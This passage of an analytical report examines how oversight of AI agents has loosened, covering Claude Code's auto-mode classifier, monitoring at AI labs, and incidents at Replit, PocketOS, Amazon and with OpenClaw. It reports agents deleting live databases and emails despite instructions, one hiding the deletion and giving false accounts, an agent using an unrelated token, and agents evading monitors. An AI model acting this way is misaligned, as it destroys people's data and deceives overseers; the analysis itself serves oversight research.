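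Fatigue within a session explains only part of the failure, since testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even near the start. Some may already have had the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, and others may not have recognised the danger.

The most serious objection to the experiment is that the testers had nothing to lose. The code was not theirs, the environment was artificial, and they were presumably there to finish a task. An engineer whose company's customer records are at stake has more reason to read each command before approving it. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. To match the classifier, real engineers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That seems unlikely for engineers approving routine requests late in the day, but quite possible for one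 who approves a handful of changes to a payment system each week.

Anthropic's announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have blocked in the experiment. The comparison needs that figure because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. The classifier's 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked actions comes from an earlier test on different data.

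The model of two competing firms assumed that an engineer catches half of all harmful actions. If the engineer instead catches 13.6%, as the testers did, and the other invented numbers stay the same, review saves the company about 54 cents per action and costs $1, so the company would drop it even without a rival. The classifier would save about $3.56 per action, and its only running cost is some extra computing. If real engineers perform anything like the testers, a company has reason to switch to the classifier without any competitive pressure, and the switch makes outsiders safer.

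### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Tests on actual use gave a similar result but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated how much harm each session did and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

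These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions of each kind. Suppose it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. A million sessions of each kind would then include 63 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, reversing auto mode's advantage. Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different tasks or been more careful. And some manual sessions probably contained commands that nobody reviewed, because many users had written broad standing permissions.

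The classifier's worst result came from an earlier test by Anthropic, in which it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions where the agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the change's history.

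The user knows what they meant by "clean up", while the classifier has to infer it from the conversation. The experiment with testers could not show this advantage because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so consent was rarely in question. The 52 actions don't allow a fair comparison between people and software either, since some were collected because an employee had refused them. Together, the two tests suggest that software is much better than people at noticing obvious danger in a long series of requests. An attentive user may still be better at noticing that the agent has misunderstood an instruction.

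When Anthropic launched auto mode, its developers wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. They built it mainly for people who would otherwise skip all checks. By August the company was comparing auto mode with an average user who clicks through approval requests, and on that basis made it the default for everyone who had not chosen a mode. Its warnings also narrowed, from recommending auto mode for isolated environments in March to recommending personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems in August.

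Some of this shift was justified, because the classifier had improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed some of the successful ones to Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had kept back. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never received. Of these, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

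A second outside test provides little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier stops attacks, because the models resisted almost all of them on their own. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, in 72 scenarios with 10 attempts each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But even with all permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average.

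Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran or paid for every one of these tests. It also reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, because enthusiastic programmers may both adopt new features early and write more code. Still, a gain like this would give a company a reason to want the tests to favour automation, so there is reason to ask for independent replication, especially of the experiment with testers. However, not all the results are favourable to Anthropic, and it published the 17% figure itself.

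### Did competition drive the change?

Anthropic said its reasons were safety and longer uninterrupted work, and did not cite any rival's decision. In its announcement, it mentioned OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, only as a comparison in the Trajectory Labs test. In that test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex's Auto-review mode, and 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date.

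Codex therefore had comparable modes by July 2026, before Anthropic changed its default, but offering a mode is different from making it the default. Showing a race would require the dates on which Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google's coding agents changed their own defaults, along with signs that Anthropic was responding to those changes. Without those dates, the Claude Code record cannot show whether Anthropic followed, led or ignored its competitors.

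If competition forces companies to drop a safeguard they value, they can be expected to support a rule that makes everyone keep it. Anthropic argued against such rules in February, six months before the change, saying that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company evidently didn't see manual approval as a valuable safeguard that competition was forcing it to abandon.

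Competition may still have had an indirect effect. Customers have a reason to prefer a tool that interrupts less if it produces more code, and a company can respond to that preference without mentioning a competitor. There is more direct evidence that convenience played a role, because users were turning off the checks themselves while Anthropic's default still required them.

Greater trust in the agent is a weaker explanation. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But an agent can succeed more often and still occasionally do something disastrous. In one later session at the company, the agent tried to shut down software running in about 2,000 places at once and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier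 stopped it. Anthropic has published no evidence that such attempts became rarer before it changed the default. It argues instead that the classifier reviews actions better than the people it replaced.

### Automated approval in place of nominal approval

The new default mainly replaced human approval with automated approval, and for many users human approval had already become a formality. To a lesser extent, it also removed review altogether. Edits inside the project folder used to wait for the user's approval, and now they usually go ahead without human or automated review. The change did little to widen the agent's permissions, because Claude Code could already reach the same files and networks if the user approved.

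Anthropic made this change deliberately, after testing, and announced it in advance, unlike the way users had accumulated standing permissions. Auto mode partly reverses that accumulation by setting aside rules that would let any program run, so those commands go to the classifier again. But the new default doesn't automatically reach the people who took the greatest risks, because anyone who deliberately starts each session with all checks bypassed can still do so. It applies first to people who had never changed the setting. Those who approved requests without reading them are probably safer now, but those who read carefully may have lost a better check than the classifier that replaced it.

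This counts against the strong version of the claim about deployment choices, in which people keep approving individual actions, but much less against the weak version. The classifier does block some actions, forbidden actions stay forbidden, and a company can still put the agent in a sandbox, much as trading firms rely on automated limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected human approval to fail in roughly this way.

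The extension to other Claude apps in October has less evidence behind it. Anthropic said that it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the published data applied only to Claude Code. Automating approval carries unusually little risk in software, because programmers can test code before they release it and restore an earlier version afterwards, whereas nobody can recall a sent email in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, customers have been able to let Claude send email and change calendars through Microsoft 365 since July, once an administrator consents. If the automated check now covers those actions too, Anthropic has expanded Claude's permissions and reduced human approval in the same product within four months.

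Anthropic has kept human approval for some actions outside coding. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that when Claude works in a web browser, it still asks before certain costly or irreversible steps, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. These requests should be much rarer than requests to run shell commands, so users are more likely to read them.

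## Business agents: permissions widened, then sometimes cut back after failures

A programmer who gives Claude Code too much freedom mostly puts their own work at risk. Businesses connect agents to customer records, email accounts and live websites, where a mistake can hurt people who never chose to use an agent. It is harder to tell how far these businesses have loosened their limits, because each sets its own permissions and few publish them. Most of the available figures come from companies that sell security products.

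### What firms report

In an October 2026 survey by the security company Illumio, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that about three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work. 84% said they could see how their AI systems reach data, but only 49% could audit every action an agent took. If everyone answered the questions on approvals and auditing, at least 21% of the organisations had dropped some approvals and couldn't audit everything their agents did.

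Illumio benefits when customers worry about agents. Security MEA's *Illumio Redefines Breach Containment for the AI Era* describes how the company markets its breach-containment software as a response to them. The 70% figure also relies on people's memory of the previous year and doesn't show how much each organisation changed. An organisation that lets an agent reset passwords counts the same as one that lets it pay suppliers.

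Other answers in the survey are better evidence of delegation creep, because they concern whether anyone decided what the agents should be allowed to do. Sixty-two per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the least popular option. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, told Zorz that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful. He said organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

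A survey by Darktrace, another security company, found more caution. Only 14% of security professionals let AI fix problems in their security operations without a person's approval, while 70% let it act with approval. Both surveys could be right, because Darktrace asked about one kind of work, in which a wrong move might lock staff out of their own systems, while Illumio asked about any action.

The wording of a question also affects how well firms seem to know what their agents are doing. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that only 23% of the more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed by Rubrik, which sells data security software, claimed full visibility of the agents in their systems. Illumio's figure was 84%, although its question was also about visibility.

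Measuring change properly requires putting the same survey question to firms more than once. Intelligibberish's *77% of Security Teams Say They're Unprepared for AI Agent Attacks* reports, second-hand, that the share of organisations with a formal AI policy in Darktrace's survey fell from 45% to 37% in a year. That would fit with firms adopting agents faster than they write rules for them. But a firm without a written policy may still keep its agents' permissions narrow, and the two years' surveys may have reached different kinds of firms.

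### What Anthropic could see of other firms' agents

Anthropic has evidence of what agents did that doesn't depend on managers' memories. In late 2025 and early 2026, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from companies that build their own products on its models, and its model Claude classified each call. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message.

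About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000 in the sample, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are consistent with Illumio's, because Anthropic counted actions and Illumio counted organisations. Suppose 100 firms have agents that take the same number of actions at each firm, and people at first approve every action. Seventy of the firms then stop requiring approval for a tenth of their agents' actions. In a survey, 70% of firms would say they had loosened a limit, but people would still be approving 93% of all actions.

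Anthropic's figure for human involvement is probably too high. When its staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages handles text written by people who aren't supervising it. The figure may also miss some involvement, since a customer may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

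People also appeared to be involved less often in complex tasks, where an agent has more decisions to make. They appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set them harder tasks. These figures compare tasks at one time, so they can't show whether involvement was falling.

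Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to find and undo. Long coding sessions also count for more in the sample than an agent that sends one invoice a day. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an interest in showing that customers supervise them. But a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, also found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people.

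The 0.8% figure is also weak because whether an action is reversible often depends on the system that receives the request, and the request itself may give no sign of it. In April 2026, for example, an agent used by the software company PocketOS deleted a database. The same deletion would have been reversible for 48 hours if someone had made it through the hosting company's website.

### Instructions that failed to stop an agent

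In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing it. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the live database anyway. It then hid the deletion and gave false accounts of it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The separation was meant to remove the agent's access to live data, which Lemkin's instruction had left in place.

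The best-known case of a failed instruction involved Summer Yue, an AI safety specialist and the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to her main email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

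The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt by the agent to delete emails, but a speaker at a trade fair later claimed that it had deleted the entire inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait.

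Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well for weeks, and she said this had made her overconfident. The test inbox was too small to trigger the failure, so more testing there would not have revealed it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, asked what hope there was for other users if a specialist could make this mistake. More expertise might not have helped much, because Yue had the right limit in mind and had even deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Her limit was weak because it existed only as text that the agent had to keep and obey.

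A limit enforced outside the model doesn't depend on what is in the model's context, so it still applies after compaction shortens the conversation. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes such a limit for shell commands. Before running a command, OpenClaw checks it against the user's settings, which are stored in a file on the computer where the command will run. If the settings require approval, OpenClaw holds the command until somebody answers. If the request can't reach anyone, OpenClaw refuses the command by default.

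These approvals cover shell commands, so they would not necessarily stop an agent that deletes email through another tool. A read-only login would have been a simpler limit for Yue's request, because an agent only needs to read mail to suggest deletions. Yue presumably wanted the agent to carry out the deletions once she had agreed to them, though, and a second login for that would have been a nuisance to set up. Writing an instruction to wait takes a few seconds, which helps explain why people rely on instructions even when they know that restricting access is safer.

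After the deletions, the agent saved a new rule to its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". Saving the rule to memory may protect it from compaction, but it is another written instruction and works only if the agent follows it.

OpenClaw's makers left the choice to users. In May 2026, three months later, OpenClaw still ran commands on a single trusted user's computer without asking for approval, unless that user had tightened the settings. The documentation calls this default intentional and advises people to start with the smallest access that works and "widen it as you gain confidence", which is roughly what Yue had done. OpenClaw also has an audit command that looks for settings that have become looser than the user thinks, including standing permissions for programs that can run any code. It is one of the few tools that check for delegation creep directly, but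 users have to remember to run it.

Meta had banned its employees from using OpenClaw earlier that February because of security concerns, and TechBriefly reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon did the same. These bans, the strictest limits in any of the cases here, came before the inbox incident, so large firms do sometimes restrict an agent before it harms them.

### PocketOS: a password that could do too much

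PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

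Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent searched for an API token, a password that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete storage. Railway carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The backups that PocketOS could see were deleted too, and the most recent copy it could still use was three months old.

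The next day, customers arrived at rental counters and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the data by about 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Early accounts such as OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) therefore overstate the permanent loss. The disruption still affected rental firms and drivers who had no part in setting up the agent.

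PocketOS had also relied on written rules, which told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent quoted such a rule and wrote that it had broken it. A language model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of why it acted, but the agent's ability to quote the rule suggests that it had the rule available and acted against it. This was probably a different failure from Yue's, in which OpenClaw lost its instruction during compaction. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* observed that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

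Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens all had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. But Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one workspace or project, and that Crane's had the broadest scope available. Abdelwahab conceded that the company hadn't made the right choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to more access than the work required. One person at PocketOS created a powerful token for a minor job, and it stayed in a file that an agent could later read. The agent could therefore delete the live database without anyone at PocketOS having decided that it should be able to.

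Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to those ordered by programs. Customers who deleted a volume on its website already had that time to change their minds, but a program's deletion took effect at once. The agent's permissions were no narrower, since an agent with the same token could still order the deletion, but the customer could now cancel it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have been long enough at PocketOS. It would help less with an archive that nobody opens for a month.

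The change to tokens was less definite. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose them. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's support forum, customers welcomed the delay but still wanted tokens with narrower permissions.

A later scare shows how a technical limit can protect an inattentive user. In May 2026 another customer, danniel-porto, wrote *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, believing that Railway's own agent had erased a database while trying to repair it. Railway's support bot replied that the deletion had never taken effect. Railway's agent can only propose destructive changes, which the customer must then apply. The screenshots showed that the proposed changes had been discarded. Railway had this safeguard before the PocketOS incident, but the agent in Cursor bypassed it by sending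 its command directly to Railway's servers.

### Amazon and human review

Amazon's response to failures is harder to establish because the company disputes much of what newspapers have reported. In December 2025, a tool that shows customers what they spend on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) repeated the newspaper's account of a 13-hour outage. Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed "misconfigured access controls", which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS was entirely false.

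Both sides agree that the engineer had too much access. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers involved had not needed the second person's approval normally required.

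Giving an agent all of its operator's permissions carries an extra risk, though Amazon may be right that an engineer could have caused the same outage by hand. People with broad access usually use a small part of it, whereas an agent searching for a way to finish a task may try anything it can access, as the one at PocketOS did. Whether the outage counts as an AI error or a user error matters little to the argument that deployment choices limit agents, because the permission was a deployment choice that Amazon got wrong.

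Amazon then voluntarily restored a human check by requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't explained who counts as a peer or whether the rule applied to access by agents. If the employees' account is right, these engineers had been able to skip this check before the rule made it compulsory.

A second reported return to human review may never have happened. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve changes made with AI. It cited an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, and a briefing that mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked partly to such changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied requiring this approval. The company acknowledged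 only one incident related to AI and said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as fact anyway, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* later used it as a lesson for other companies. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon didn't adopt, or one that applied only to some teams. Without better evidence, the March report shouldn't count as a case of a company restoring human approval.

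The one incident that Amazon linked to AI shows a limit of human review. Amazon, quoted by Wharton, said an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The agent needed no permission to change anything, because a person made the change. A senior engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer had known the wiki was out of date.

By June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, was openly questioning human review of agents. He said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, reports that Brandwine gave a talk on the normalisation of deviance in 2017, so he didn't invent the argument to defend agents. Brandwine compared reviewers to hospital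 staff who stop responding to alarms after many false ones. He offered no measurements, but his description fits Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among routine requests.

Brandwine's position is compatible with the peer review that Amazon introduced after the December outage. He accepted human review where a company "absolutely" needs it but objected to humans reviewing requests at high speed. Engineers rarely ask for access to a live system, and such a request is serious, while an agent may ask to run hundreds of commands in a day. Amazon doesn't appear to have withdrawn the peer review, though it has published little about how the rule works in practice.

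Amazon uses several layers of permissions instead of repeated approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs separate its actions from its operator's. This is a clear improvement on treating an agent as an extension of the engineer, if Amazon applies it consistently. The person who deploys an agent remains responsible for any outage it causes.

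Brandwine also found that an agent denied permission to delete a database may look for another way to delete it. Amazon gets much better results when it tells the agent why the action is forbidden, for instance because it would disrupt customers. Written instructions can therefore reduce how often an agent tries something harmful, with enforced limits there to stop the remaining attempts.

Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer this approach. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, notes that Amazon sells services for running agents, and customers would find them less useful if a person had to approve every action. Brandwine said that Amazon weighs the danger of untested software against "the risk of falling behind". His statement is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than anything in Anthropic's explanation of Claude Code's new default,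 although he was describing a general trade-off rather than the removal of a particular check.

Engineers at Amazon face a similar pressure from within the company. In November 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). The accompanying memo says that if AI tools don't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing". But *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) points out that the same memo recommends tracking the teams that use AI least and warns that people who don't adopt it are falling behind. The memo doesn't tell anyone to skip a check, but an engineer who worries about appearing in the bottom tenth for AI use has a reason to give an agent a task they would otherwise have done themselves.

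### Who cut back, and for how long

The companies and users in these cases responded in different ways, and some of the changes are much better documented than others.

| Case | Who made the change | What changed | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit, which made the agent | Technical limit: development kept apart from live data | Unclear |
| Amazon's cloud business, December 2025 | Amazon, for its own staff | Human check: peer review for access to live systems | No known withdrawal, but few details |
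| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | The agent, in its own memory | Written instruction to get approval first | Unclear |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Amazon, according to the Financial Times | Human check: senior approval of AI-assisted changes | Amazon denies requiring it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway, which hosted the data | Technical limit: 48 hours to cancel a deletion | No known withdrawal |

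Companies that supplied a tool or service made most of the confirmed changes voluntarily, without a court order like the one that forced the Australian government to change its Robodebt scheme. A supplier can protect many customers at once, including those who never read about the accident, but it can repair only its own part of the system. Railway, for example, could delay deletions on its own servers but couldn't make Cursor's agent stop looking through files for passwords. By the time Railway restored the data, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

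The technical limits should also be easier to keep than the human checks. A 48-hour delay uses some of Railway's storage but takes nobody's time unless something goes wrong, so the company has little competitive reason to remove it. Peer review takes a colleague's time at every request, so the pressure to weaken it will return whenever a team is in a hurry.

Five well-known incidents can't show how often companies cut permissions after a failure. Three in four organisations in Illumio's survey had at least one security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year, and most of these cases never reached the news. Some of these organisations may have restricted their agents afterwards, and others may not have. A survey that asked what each organisation changed would be more informative than another count of incidents.

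Railway's history suggests that an accident isn't always enough to prompt a fix. A customer had asked for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In the support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletions ordered by a program were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website. Railway knew about this gap and had documented it, and closed it within days of Crane's post, which had drawn wide attention to it.

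## AI companies: handing research and review to their own agents

The companies that make the most capable agents also use them to build the next ones. A faulty agent in a car rental business can delete bookings, but one that helps to train or test its successor could pass on its faults. These companies compete directly, so the effects of rivalry should be easier to see here than in most businesses.

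*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers what the companies have disclosed about this work and divides the work into three parts that a company can hand to agents separately: doing the research and engineering, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. For example, a company could let agents write all its code while people still read every line. The handoff would be complete once agents developed their own successors without human direction, review or approval.

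Pistillo and colleagues work for Apollo Research, which tested Claude Code's classifier for Anthropic. They want governments to set reporting standards and want outside assessors to check the companies' reports, which would create more work for firms like Apollo. But most of their figures come from the companies themselves.

### Doing the work

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company added to its codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the share was above 80% in May and in the low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. Anthropic has used more than one definition of the share, which may account for some of the growth. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that the 80% figure covered production code, and that the share was already 90% with scripts and experiments included.

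Authorship is also a poor measure of control, because an engineer who specifies a change, reads the result and accepts it has delegated only the writing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closer to measuring control by sorting research and development according to how much of each task Claude handles. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the result. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, it at least did large pieces under close human direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

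Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used in these estimates. In the company's earlier study of tool calls, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and the same mistake here would make the 26% too low. The definition used for that figure includes human approval, so even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that people have stopped approving a quarter of the work.

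Google DeepMind's figures suggest less delegation. The company reported in October 2026 that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, although AI wrote most of its production code. It also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The two companies measured different things, so the remaining 12% of Google's code changes can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%. But Google's report is a reason not to assume that Anthropic is typical of the industry.

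METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

### Reviewing the work

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the codebase. The company ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so the result is a good reason to add Claude to human review. To justify replacing people with Claude, Anthropic would also need to know how many bugs Claude would have missed that people did catch.

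About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, and AI monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before a person sees any of them. People then read about 50, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), cited by Pistillo and colleagues.

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, people read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read at most one in a million. OpenAI's disclosures imply that human reviewers see between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions.

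Reading 50 transcripts may be enough for adequate oversight if nearly all flags are false alarms and the filters pass on the worst cases. But if one flagged transcript in 1,000 showed serious misconduct, there would be 100 of these a week, and people would miss at least half of them even if the filters worked perfectly.

Neither company has published the test that would settle this. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. American airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray displays.

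The share of agents' work that humans review can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. If reviewers keep reading 50 transcripts a week while the number of agents doubles, the share they read halves. That would be delegation creep even if every new agent had narrow permissions and was added for a good reason.

Most of this review happens after the agent has acted, so delays also matter. In one incident at OpenAI, an agent found a way to reach a chatbot outside the company. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

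Companies sometimes extend their checks. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The attack on Hugging Face also became public that summer, so the outside test may not have been the only reason for the change. The added review is automated and does not necessarily mean that people read more.

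### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic claimed in its August report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

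This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not ask for any redactions.

METR's judgement is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect capabilities to keep rising and rely on outside limits to keep capable systems safe. If METR is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that Anthropic's limits work, because its agents may have been unable to cause one even without them. Better models would remove the protection that this inability provides, and Anthropic would then depend on safeguards that METR found less convincing.

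The margin may already be shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from automated research, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

### Deciding what to do

People have kept more control over decisions than over the work or its review. They still set the overall direction of research, and senior staff and safety committees still make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model.

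Pistillo and colleagues go further than their evidence when they say in their summary that the rise to 26% means companies are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and deployment. An agent that leads a task from a general request makes many small choices, such as which test to run next, but leading the task doesn't give it authority to release a model. In the body of their report, they call decision-making the least advanced of the three transfers.

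Agents show signs of becoming able to set directions within a project. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak model did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

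Anthropic also asked Claude to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked such moments, the test can show that the models improved but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

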